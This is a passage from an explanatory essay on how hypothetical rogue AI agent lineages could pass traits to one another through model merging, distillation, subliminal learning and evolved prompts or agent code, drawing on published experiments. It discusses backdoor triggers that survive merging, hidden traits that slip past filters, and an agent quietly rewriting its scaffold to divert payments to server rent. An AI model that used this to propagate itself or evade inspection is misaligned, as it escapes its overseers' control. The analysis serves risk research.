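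Blending also reduces variation when both variants are common. If half the agents in a large population spend 10 percent and half spend 30 percent, the variance is 100. After each agent merges its model with a random partner's, a quarter of the offspring spend 10 percent, half spend 20 and a quarter spend 30, so the variance is 50. Each further round halves the variance again. After ten rounds, less than 0.1 percent of the original variance remains, so selection would have almost no variation to act on.

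Genetic inheritance does not average away variation, because a child either inherits a particular copy of a gene or does not. Gilestro adds that Jenkin's argument fails even under blending if the same mutations keep arising. In a rogue lineage, new fine-tuning could replace the variation that averaging removed.

Agents could also keep traits whole by collecting adapters from several lineages, without merging them, and using whichever suits each task. Gilestro compared this approach, called routing, with averaging three adapters for a 7-billion-weight model. On hard puzzles, the averaged adapter scored 41 percent, the same as the best single adapter, and routing scored 50 percent. On easier puzzles, though, the merged adapter beat the best single one, by 87 to 81 percent. Biologists call this kind of benefit the Fisher–Muller effect, in which changes that arose in separate lineages come together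 in one descendant instead of competing.

### Why the parents need a common base

Averaging two models' weights requires every weight in one to have a counterpart in the other, so the models need the same architecture, meaning the same layers with matrices of the same size. Even then, weights in the same position may have different functions. For example, a network might have one neuron that responds to money and another that responds to computer code. Swapping the two neurons along with all their connections leaves the network's output unchanged. But averaging the original network with the swapped version gives two neurons that each respond partly to money and partly to code, and the network works badly.

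Networks trained from different random starting weights have their neurons in different orders, while fine-tuned versions of one base model normally keep its order. Gilestro trained two small image classifiers from different random starting weights. Averaging their weights increased the error by 0.04, but by only 0.001 after a program matched up their neurons. When the two networks had learned different labels for the same images, averaging increased the error by 0.50, and matching the neurons did not help.

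It is less clear how far two relatives can diverge before merging fails. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, write that merging becomes impractical when training has moved models far from their base. They suggest that populations of models could split into separate "species" that merge only among themselves. Gilestro's experiments indicate that conflicts between what two models have learned matter more than how far the models have diverged. Adapters trained on different tasks merged better after twelve passes through their data than after one. Merging failed when two adapters had learned opposite responses to the same request, such as sorting a list in ascending or descending order when the user hadn't specified which. The merged models scored 2 to 16 percent on such requests, compared with 23 to 25 percent for the parents. But Gilestro also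 cites studies in which longer training made merging worse.

A merged model can't keep both parents' habits where they conflict. If C's model has learned to spend 30 percent of its income on servers and another agent's has learned to spend 5 percent, the merged model must depart from at least one of these habits. Agents could look for such conflicts before merging by asking both models the same questions. In a study of 39 pairs of adapters, Gilestro found that pairs that disagreed more often tended to lose more accuracy when merged (rank correlation 0.45). The distance between the adapters' weights had no detectable relationship with the loss of accuracy.

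### TIES and DARE

Changes can also interfere at individual weights. Suppose three models have changed the same weight by +0.4, +0.2 and -0.3. The average is only +0.1, so most of the change cancels out. A method called TIES tries to prevent this in three steps:

1. It keeps the largest changes in each task vector and sets the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, it adds up the remaining changes and notes the sign of the total. In the example, the total is +0.3, so the sign is positive.
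3. It averages only the changes with that sign. The average of +0.4 and +0.2 is +0.3.

The third model's change to this weight is lost completely. Where only one model has changed a weight, TIES keeps the full change, because it leaves zeros out of the average. It would therefore merge models A and B into (1.4, 0.7).

DARE randomly sets a fraction p of the changes in each task vector to zero and divides the rest by 1 - p. If p is 0.9, about one change in ten remains and becomes ten times larger, so the expected total stays the same. Two models then rarely change the same weight, since the chance that both changes to a given weight remain is 1 percent. People often apply DARE before TIES.

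These methods depend heavily on their settings. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) merged a Japanese language model with two English mathematics models, all descended from Mistral-7B. The best parent solved 30.0 percent of the mathematics problems in a Japanese test set. With commonly used settings, a TIES merge solved 4.4 percent and a merge using both methods solved 35.2 percent.

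### Breeding models by merging

Akiba and colleagues, at the company Sakana AI, then used an evolutionary algorithm to find better settings. Each candidate merge had six settings, two for each parent: the share of its changes to keep and how strongly to apply them. The algorithm tried nine candidates at a time, scored the merged models on 1,069 problems and moved the next nine toward the settings that had scored well. After 1,000 trials, the best model solved 52.0 percent of 250 separate problems. Fine-tuning the parents on the same 1,069 problems gave at most 43.2 percent.

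The parents' strengths in the best recipe added up to nearly 2, compared with 1 in an average, so the successful merge was closer to adding the task vectors than to averaging them. One parent could already solve 30 percent of the problems, so *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, overstates the result when it describes it as a capability that neither parent had.

Akiba and colleagues evolved only the recipes, and the three parents stayed the same throughout. In M2N2, the method of Abrantes and colleagues, merged models can become parents themselves. For its main test on language models, M2N2 kept an archive of 15 models, all descended from a mathematics model and a model for shopping on websites. It repeated these steps:

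- It chose one parent with a high total score. Models had to share the credit for each test question, so a model that was the only one to solve a question earned more than one of ten that solved it.
- It chose a partner that did well on questions the first parent failed.
- It cut both models' lists of weights at a random point and mixed them in one ratio before the cut and the opposite ratio after it.
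- It added the offspring to the archive if it beat the worst model there.

The table compares the parents with models bred in three ways, using the same number of evaluations:

| Model | Mathematics score | Web-shopping score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics parent | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Shopping parent | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| Simpler genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
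| Search for one mixing ratio per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

The model produced by M2N2 kept nearly all of the shopping skill but lost almost half of the mathematics skill. Its mathematics score was about midway between its parents' scores, as expected from blending, but its shopping score was far above the midpoint. Merging was the only source of variation, because Abrantes and colleagues left out random mutation, which they say does not work well in large models.

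Most methods from 2026 are meant to make the search more efficient. *EvoGM* (2026) trains a generative model to propose mixing ratios and uses the best merged models as parents in the next round. *Darwin Family* (2026) screens recipes with an estimate that takes little compute, then builds only the most promising models for full testing. *Model Merging* (2026) reports experiments that bred mathematics models for Japanese, Romanian, German and Dutch with populations of 25 and only seven rounds. In all these experiments, people chose the original parents and the tests used to select models or recipes.

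Gilestro followed merging for six generations in three lineages of adapters on a 1.5-billion-weight model. Each lineage learned one new skill per generation, in a different order, and practiced its old ones. The final accuracy over all six skills depended on the rule for merging:

| Rule | Final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 80 |
| Merge only if the result beats the unmerged parent | 79 |
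| Always merge with an ancestor from three generations earlier | 66 |
| Always merge with another lineage | 27 |

Lineages that could refuse a merge had an early advantage, 68 to 60 percent, because their partners had skills they lacked. By the end, every lineage had learned all six skills, so partners had nothing more to offer. Copying the best lineage over the worst after each generation did not change this outcome. Merging might have helped for longer if the lineages had kept learning different things, as rogue lineages in different lines of work probably would. The collapse under compulsory merging is harder to explain. It came at about the same time whether the lineages learned conflicting skills early or late, so conflict alone did not determine its timing.

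### Unwanted traits

Whether misconduct passes through a merge depends largely on whether both parents have it. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, used adapters trained on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice. Both caused the broad misconduct known as emergent misalignment. The researchers merged these two adapters with each other and also merged one of them with a harmless adapter. The table shows how much of the broad misconduct remained in Qwen2.5-14B. For two misaligned parents, 100 percent is the weighted average of their rates:

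| Share of the second adapter in the merge (%) | Misconduct left if the second is also misaligned (%) | Misconduct left if the second is harmless (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89 | 78 |
| 25 | 84 | 51 |
| 40 | 96 | 10 |
| 50 | 95 | 1 |

An equal merge with a harmless adapter halved the changes to the weights but removed nearly all the broad misconduct. Behavior can therefore fade much faster than the weight changes that produced it, and C's spending habit might disappear after a single merge. A trait that both parents share survives almost intact, even if they acquired it through different training. Repeated merging would thus tend to preserve common traits and eliminate rare ones.

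Merging removed less of the narrow misconduct than of the broad misconduct. When the harmless adapter made up 40 percent of the merge, the model trained on bad medical advice kept 10 percent of its broad misconduct but 37 percent of its tendency to give bad medical advice. An agent that tested only for broad misconduct could wrongly conclude that merging had solved the problem. TIES removed more of both kinds than plain averaging did. When the harmless adapter made up 10 percent of the merge, 48 percent of the broad misconduct remained with TIES and 85 percent with plain averaging. Zhou and Rodolà tested only adapters, so full weight files might behave differently.

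In the same study, merging did not reproduce a skill gained by training on two tasks together. An adapter trained on both tasks together extracted a secret word from another model's internal activity 23.7 percent of the time. Adapters trained on either task alone succeeded at most 9.5 percent of the time, and no merge of the two exceeded 12.6 percent. Some abilities apparently require training on both tasks at once.

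Hidden triggers designed to survive merging can be more durable. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which such triggers survived merging in image classifiers. In another case, merging several models that each seemed harmless produced one with a working trigger. Most of this work concerns wrong labels or fixed outputs, and much less is known about harmful conduct in chat models. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) treats a hidden trigger as a task vector, which the task vectors of other models can strengthen or weaken. A trait that survived merging unusually well could spread through a population of merging agents even if it did not help them reproduce.

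### What two rogue lineages would need

A recent paper by the biologist Eörs Szathmáry and colleagues lists merging as one way evolving AI systems could preserve and recombine useful changes, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. The experiments support the claim that merging can recombine changes, but whether a change survives a merge depends on the method and the other model.

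Suppose C wants to merge its model with the model of agent E, which comes from an unrelated lineage. One agent must send the other its weights or an adapter, which rules out agents that use their model through a company's API. E's weights could contain a hidden trigger, so C would also have to trust E or find a way to test for triggers.

The two models must also share a base model. Gilestro notes that most of the more than three million models on Hugging Face by 2026 descended from a few base models, so unrelated agents could easily meet this condition by chance. But if C uses a Qwen model and E uses a Llama model, they cannot merge their weights in the ordinary way.

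Merging is simple arithmetic and requires no training. According to Sakana AI's *Evolutionary Model Merge* (2024), free software tools already include its evolutionary method. Testing the merged models takes far more computing than merging them. The search by Akiba and colleagues required about a million answers (1,000 models times 1,069 problems). M2N2 ran for about a day on four H100 processors, which would cost roughly $240 to $290 at the rental prices given earlier. C could save money by trying a few mixing ratios and keeping its old model unless a merge did better, the rule that prevented collapse in Gilestro's experiment.

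C would still need a suitable test, and would probably have to use a quick one, as with fine-tuning. If that test measured only programming skill, C could lose its spending habit without detecting the loss.

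## Distillation from one lineage to another

Even if agents C and E use models too different to merge, E could send C a few thousand questions and train its own model on the replies. This is called distillation, with C's model as the teacher and E's as the student.

### Training on text and training on probabilities

In the simpler form of distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, write the loss as

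L_text = −(1/N) Σ log p_S(y_t | s_t)

Here y_t is the fragment of text that the teacher picked at position t, s_t is everything before it, p_S is the probability the student assigns to that fragment, and N is the number of fragments. This is ordinary fine-tuning, with the teacher's replies as the examples.

In the other form, the student tries to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible fragment v:

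L_prob = (1/N) Σ_t Σ_v p_T(v | s_t) log [p_T(v | s_t) / p_S(v | s_t)]

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose the next fragment is the share of income to spend on servers, and the options are 30, 20 and 10 percent. C's model gives these options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while E's model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.085.

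Training on probabilities gives E's model all three of C's numbers at once. Training on text gives it only one pick, and one time in five that pick is 20, which pushes E's model away from C's usual choice. These errors average out only over many examples. Chen and colleagues measured the difference by adding a steering vector, a known list of numbers, to a teacher's internal activity to make it favor a certain animal. The student had to recover the vector from the teacher's continuations of number sequences. A few hundred sequences were enough to recover it almost exactly when the student trained on probabilities, but when it trained on text, the recovery was still much less accurate after tens of thousands.

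For the first form, an agent needs only the teacher's replies, which it can get through an API or from stored text. For the second, it normally has to run the teacher's weights or get help from someone who does. The two models should also divide text into the same fragments. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used only the fragments both models shared when the divisions differed. They also had the student write the text while the teacher supplied probabilities at each position, which requires a working teacher throughout training.

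### Why distillation can cross between architectures

Distillation, unlike merging, compares only the two models' outputs, and the student's gradient determines how its weights change. The models can therefore differ in size and in the kinds of layers they have, as in the transfer of film preferences from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini described earlier.

Distillation also lets a lineage partly get around the limits of an API. An agent that runs on Claude could save Claude's replies and train an open model on them. Copies that ran on the open model would then inherit some of Claude's abilities through their weights.

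The teacher doesn't have to cooperate in distillation. C would have to send E an adapter, or a weight file for a merge, but anyone who can exchange messages with C can train a model on its answers, and C might not notice.

### The subliminal learning experiment

A student usually learns what the teacher's text demonstrates. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that it can also acquire traits that the text does not show, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the main experiment, which has five steps:

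1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt (instructions at the start of every session) telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. They ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on about 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the system prompt.
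5. They ask this student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in Qwen2.5-7B. It also occurred when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers. Later experiments, including one by Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, show how large it can be:

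| Experiment | Model | Trait | Replies naming the animal before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amjith and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Cat | 8 | 42 |
| Nief and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Wolf | 8.9 | 50.4 |
| Vo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Owl | 0 | 55.6 |

The size of the effect depends heavily on the setup. The wolf result comes from a rank-32 adapter. The rate was 1 percent at rank 2 and 22 percent at rank 256. For dolphins, Nief and colleagues found no effect at any rank. They also found no effect in Llama 3.1, but in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) raised that model's preference for some animals to almost 100 percent.

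The preference did not transfer when Cloud and colleagues used different base models for the teacher and the student, such as GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model. The effect therefore seems to depend on something the teacher and the student share.

### The theorem about one gradient step

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains this. Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step toward a trait. If the student then takes a small enough step toward imitating the teacher, on any data, that step cannot increase the student's loss on the objective that trained the teacher toward the trait.

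A model with two weights shows why. It multiplies each of its two input numbers by the corresponding weight and adds the results. Training for the trait changed the teacher's weights by (0.2, −0.1). On an unrelated input of (1, 1), the teacher's output is 0.1 higher than the student's. At a learning rate of 0.5, training the student to reduce this gap raises each of its weights by 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05.

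The student has moved toward the trait if each of its weight changes, multiplied by the teacher's change to the same weight, adds up to a positive total. Here the total is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.05 × (−0.1) = 0.005, so the student's trait loss falls slightly, even though its second weight moved in the wrong direction. For any input, the total equals the learning rate times the square of the gap between the outputs (here 0.5 × 0.1²), so it can't be negative. If the student had started from different weights, part of the gap would come from that difference, and imitation could move the student toward or away from the trait.

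The theorem covers only one small step, and it allows the movement toward the trait to be zero. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training in a small image network. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits. The student started from the same initial weights and trained on images of random noise, where it learned to match the teacher on only three extra outputs that did not stand for any digit. It then recognized 55 percent of real digits, compared with about 10 percent by chance. The imitation step pointed toward the trait in 78 percent of cases, though very weakly (average cosine similarity 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction). When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed toward the trait, accuracy fell to 10 percent.

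In language models, the shared element may be a steering vector. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a system prompt about an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a fairly constant direction. Training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the acquired behavior. The shift also changes which numbers a model picks, but this effect is mostly specific to each model. When the researchers applied OLMo's own vector for love of an animal, OLMo became worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen model with the same trait.

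Hadley and Gultepe suggest that the link between animals and numbers is an accident of each model's weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If the link depended on meaning (such as cats with nine, for their nine lives), noise should have weakened it.

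### Hidden transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues tested how closely related the two models must be. They used small models that shared some parts of their history but not others, and compared each student with controls that had trained on numbers from an unbiased model:

| What the teacher and student share | Students above every control (%) | Median increase among those students (points) |
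|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Same order of training data, different initial weights | 16 | 1.9 |
| Neither, but same architecture and data | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18 | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14 | 2.5 |

The increase is in the model's probability of naming the teacher's animal. Hidden transfer can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but the effect is then usually small. Some of the larger effects in Pythia also came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

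Preferences passed between models more easily when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities, doing so in 26 of 30 pairs. But those probabilities included the ones for the animal names, so the signal was not entirely hidden. When Tang and colleagues removed the animal names from a version of this training, almost none of the preference passed from the 160-million-weight Pythia to the 410-million-weight one. Outside that test, the 160-million-weight model passed its preference to every larger Pythia up to 2.8 billion weights but acquired little from any of them.

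The clearest negative result comes from *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), which trained a Qwen teacher to count letters and then trained a Nemotron model on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. Nemotron then counted correctly 9.5 percent of the time, about the same as before. It reached 80.9 percent when trained directly on counting examples, so it could learn the skill but did not pick it up from the teacher's answers to unrelated questions.

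Numbers may be especially poor at carrying hidden traits between unrelated models. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), these traits can pass between different models when the questions cover a broad range of subjects. A rogue agent that trained on another agent's work would probably use ordinary text of this kind. Many agents from separate lineages would also share a base model.

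### Which traits transfer, and how accurately

Dubiński and colleagues also tested more complex traits, using the same base model for teacher and student:

| Trait | Teacher (%) | Student (%) | Comparison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 95.2 | 59.8 | 27.3 (untrained model) |
| Answering in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | 95.5 | 23.5 | 0.0 (prompts with men's names) |
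| Trying to cheat against a chess program | nearly 100 | 58.3 | 10.9 (untrained model) |
| Predicting an arbitrary mathematical function (share of variance explained) | 92 | 38 | 27 (best linear formula) |

The student always fell short of its teacher. All the students except the letter counter trained on the teacher's probabilities. When trained on text alone, the student learned the format of the function's answers but nothing about the function. A student did learn the French rule from text, but this took 50 times as much data, and the rule appeared in at most 17 percent of answers.

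A student can also acquire a distorted version of a trait. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. Those students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39 percent of answers, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42 percent). Attitude did sometimes transfer. Students trained on numbers from a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favorite color in 65 percent of answers, against 3 percent when the teacher hated it. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students sometimes develop preferences for things similar to the teacher's favorite. By analogy, an agent that trained on C's database work might mention servers more often without adopting the 30 percent rule.

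The acquired trait may also depend on the prompt. The wolf preference in the experiment by Nief and colleagues fell from 50.4 to 12.9 percent when they removed the system prompt used in training. The owl preference that Vo and colleagues followed for ten generations disappeared when they did the same, although it was still detectable in the model's internal activity. An agent with a different scaffold from its teacher's might therefore carry a trait without showing it.

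Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact because it vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights instead of an adapter. Tang and colleagues obtained it with full fine-tuning, but in a model with only 160 million weights.

Even teachers that behave alike can differ in how well they transmit a trait. Vo and colleagues trained eight teachers that mentioned owls in every test reply. When asked for numbers, one gave usable replies 96.5 percent of the time and another only 1.5 percent. In a lineage whose teacher answered mostly in words, the filter left so little data that the trait died out at once.

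### Distillation between companies' models

AI companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distilling a competitor's model without permission is more contentious, and the public evidence for it comes mostly from the companies and governments that object to it:

- In February 2026, Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.
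- In September, three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint cybersecurity advisory that accused those three companies and Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They alleged that DeepSeek used the results to train its R1 and V3 models, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.
- The same month, Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report, gives a figure of 151 million exchanges for one campaign attributed to Alibaba.
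- On September 30, Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported OpenAI's allegation that Moonshot had used distillation on a wide scale.

DeepSeek's researchers had already disputed part of this. In the peer-review record of their 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, they denied that the model had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models.

If the allegations are broadly right, abilities already pass between separately developed lineages through text alone, against the wishes of the teacher's owner. The allegations don't establish how much the students gained, because a count of exchanges measures only effort and the accused companies also train their models in other ways. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

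A rogue agent could not easily match this scale. The campaign that Anthropic described in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account, so matching it would take thousands of accounts and the money to pay for them. But a few thousand exchanges might be enough to copy a narrow skill or a habit.

### Rare knowledge and model collapse

A student can learn only what its training data contains, so rare knowledge is easy to lose. Suppose C's model mentions a certain fact in one reply out of 10,000, and E trains on 10,000 replies. The chance that the fact never appears is 0.9999 to the power 10,000, or about 37 percent. Even if a single mention taught the fact perfectly, the fact would have only about a 10 percent chance of surviving five such generations. E could improve the odds by asking about the subject if it knew what to ask.

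In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that this kind of loss can accumulate. When they trained successive models on their predecessors' output, rare content disappeared first and then the quality of the text declined, a process they called model collapse. According to Vo and colleagues, later studies by Gerstgrasser and colleagues and by Bertrand and colleagues found that mixing real data with the models' output can prevent collapse.

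A rogue lineage could get real data from its clients' messages or the web. If each generation started from a fresh copy of a public base model, it would also keep whatever that model had already learned. The lineage would mainly lose what only the teacher had learned.

Repeated distillation can also exaggerate a trait until the model is useless, but this seems to be rare. Roe and colleagues found that a trait grew substantially stronger in only 12 of 270 runs in which models trained on documents written by their predecessors. One lineage that was seeded with superstitious optimism and trained on chat replies ended up producing mostly emojis associated with luck. Selection would probably remove such a variant quickly, because it could no longer earn money or copy itself.

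### How well the comparison with gene transfer holds

In horizontal gene transfer, a bacterium receives a piece of DNA as an intact sequence, and can pass the same sequence on. The channels between agent lineages match this to different degrees:

| Channel | What the recipient gets | What the two models must share |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | An exact copy of a separate file | The same base model, for full effect |
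| Merging | A fraction or a sum of all the other model's changes | The same base model, and no conflicting habits |
| Distillation of visible behavior | New weight changes that imitate the behavior | Only a form of output that the student can train on |
| Subliminal learning | A partial, sometimes distorted version of a trait | Usually the same or a closely related base model |

Only an adapter moves as a discrete unit. Ten agents can pass it along in turn, and the tenth will have the same file as the first. Merging is more like breeding between two parents, except that it can blend their traits instead of keeping each intact. Ordinary distillation transfers none of the teacher's weights to the student. The student copies the teacher's behavior (its phenotype) by developing its own weights (its genotype), much as one animal learns by imitating another.

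Subliminal learning falls between gene transfer and imitation. The student acquires a trait that the training text does not display, because the text carries traces of the teacher's internal state. But the student has to reconstruct the trait from those traces, and usually recovers only part of it.

The barriers also differ. Many bacteria have enzymes that cut up foreign DNA, and a loose piece of DNA usually needs a sequence similar to the bacterium's own before it can join the chromosome. Merging and subliminal learning have a barrier similar to the second one, because they need a common base model. The nearest equivalent of the enzymes would be a filter that an agent applied to its training text. Such a filter could block visible traits, but the number experiments show that hidden ones can get through.

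A distilled trait's spread would be harder to trace than an adapter's, because agents with the same adapter have files with matching checksums, while distillation leaves the student and teacher with no file in common. An observer could try to read the trait from the student's weights, as Amjith and colleagues succeeded in doing for nearly all their students. If this worked, it would identify the trait but not show whether it came from C, another teacher or the agent's own training.

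## Inherited prompts and agent code

An agent can also change its scaffold, which needs no training and works even if the model runs on a company's servers. A could pass on the 30 percent rule by adding one sentence to C's system prompt. A could instead add a few lines to the program code that move 30 percent of each payment into an account for server rent, regardless of what C's model writes.

A prompt of 2,000 words takes up about 12 kilobytes, less than a three-thousandth the size of the 44 MB adapter described earlier. People can read prompts and code, and a standard program can list every line that differs between two versions.

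### Copying, rewriting and editing

A copied prompt file is identical to the original, but if an agent writes a new prompt for its copy based on the old one, the wording changes and some rules may disappear. Suppose a prompt contains 20 rules and each rewrite loses or alters an average of 5 percent of the rules still intact. After ten generations, about 12 rules would be intact (20 × 0.95^10). Real losses would be less random, since a model would probably keep rules that looked important and drop those with no obvious purpose.

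Editing a file falls between copying and rewriting it. If the agent's editing tool can only replace whole files, the model has to write out every unchanged line again and may get some wrong. A tool that replaces a single passage leaves the rest of the file unchanged.

Researchers have built several systems that evolve prompts or agent code. The three best-known systems used models that are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The comparisons within each experiment are still useful because they help separate the effect of inheritance from the effect of trying many designs.

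### Promptbreeder

Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, evolved prompts for Google's PaLM 2-L model. Each member of the population is a small set of texts. It usually contains two task prompts, which tell the model how to answer a question, and one mutation prompt, which tells the model how to change a task prompt. In some runs it also contains examples of correct reasoning. A population of 50 typically went through 20 to 30 generations of the following steps:

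1. A program pairs the members at random and scores both on 100 questions drawn from a training set.
2. It overwrites the lower-scoring member with a copy of the higher-scoring one.
3. It changes the copy by one of nine methods, picked at random.

In the basic method, the model receives the mutation prompt M followed by the task prompt P, and writes a new task prompt. Another method changes the mutation prompt itself, using a fixed instruction H:

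P' = LLM(M + P)

M' = LLM(H + M)

The plus sign means joining two texts. A member therefore passes on both its prompts and its way of changing them. Some mutation prompts produce offspring that only loosely resemble their parents. For example, one requires the model to restate the instruction without using any of the original words.

Other methods correspond to different kinds of inheritance. In a Lamarckian method, the model guesses what instruction produced a piece of reasoning that led to a correct answer, and the guess becomes the new prompt. After any change, the program also has a 10 percent chance of replacing a task prompt with one from another member of the population, which is horizontal transfer. Another method ignores the parent and writes a prompt from the description of the problem.

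On a set of school mathematics problems, the best evolved prompt scored 83.9 percent. The best prompt from a rival method, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", scored 80.2 percent. On classifying hate speech, evolved prompts scored 89 percent, compared with 80 percent for a simple handwritten prompt.

Fernando and colleagues then tested the system with parts removed, using populations of ten. Keeping the mutation prompts fixed usually slowed progress, but starting with less varied task prompts did more harm. When they described the hate speech task only as "Solve the Problem", the full system scored 81.6 percent, but removing the Lamarckian method lowered the score to 64.6 percent. They did not test an archive of old prompts, although one of the nine methods shows the model a list of the lineage's past best prompts.

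People can read an evolved prompt without being able to explain why it works. The prompt that scored 83.9 percent consisted of the word "SOLUTION" and some punctuation. One evolved prompt for translating English into German was a line of assembly code. An inspector could easily find such a change in a rogue agent's prompt but might not know what it did.

### Meta Agent Search

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, extended the search from prompts to whole programs. In their method, Meta Agent Search, an agent is a piece of Python code that takes a question, calls a language model as many times as it needs and returns an answer. A "meta agent", which ran on GPT-4, wrote new agents in this way:

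1. A program fills an archive with handmade agents and their scores.
2. The meta agent reads the whole archive, describes a new design and writes the code, then revises it twice to make it more original.
3. The program tests the new agent on a set of questions. If the code crashes, the meta agent has up to five chances to repair it.
4. The program adds the agent and its score to the archive, and the cycle repeats.

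The meta agent sees every earlier design and can borrow from any of them, and the procedure doesn't pick one as the parent. In a run on visual puzzles from a test called ARC, the best agent combined ideas that had first appeared in rounds 5, 11 and 12. A new agent inherits whatever the meta agent takes from the code it reads, so it need not contain an exact copy of any earlier passage.

The search ran for 30 rounds on each of four subjects. People chose the questions, and the new agents ran on GPT-3.5:

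| Subject | Best handmade agent (%) | Best evolved prompt (%) | Best evolved program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics in several languages | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 |
| Mixed exam questions | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 |

The evolved-prompt column comes from a different method that changes only the prompt. The differences in the last two rows are small compared with the margins of error, which are about 3 points on each score.

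A later experiment casts doubt on how much the archive contributed. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, repeated the search on the same four subjects but varied which designs the meta agent could see. They then tested the best agent from each search on new questions:

| Designs shown to the meta agent | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| No search (best handmade agent) | 49.0 |
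| All designs so far | 52.2 |
| Only the seven handmade designs | 55.9 |
| The seven best designs so far | 55.2 |

The meta agent got worse results when it saw its whole history than when it saw none of it. Seeing only the best designs removed the disadvantage, but the results on new questions were no better than when it started from the handmade designs every time. So in this setting, inheritance across many generations had no measurable benefit over repeated one-step variation. The averages cover only three runs, and the tasks were single questions with short answers. Inheritance could matter more for complicated programs, which a model is less likely to write well in one attempt.

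El and colleagues also compared the cost of the search with its benefits. On two of the four subjects, the new agent would have to answer about 15,000 questions before its cost per correct answer fell below that of a handmade agent, and on the other two its cost would never fall that low.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The meta agent in Hu's method writes other agents but never changes itself. Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier described *Goedel Machines*, programs that may rewrite any part of their own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful by their present goals. Such proofs are not feasible for agents built on language models. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing, and made the agent that solves the test problems also write its own successor.

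The archive starts with one programming agent, which runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round has five steps:

1. A program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
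4. The program tests the child on ten programming tasks, then on 50 more if the child can still edit code. The strongest children on one of the two tests face 200 tasks in all.
5. The program adds the child to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = s / (1 + n), with s = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))

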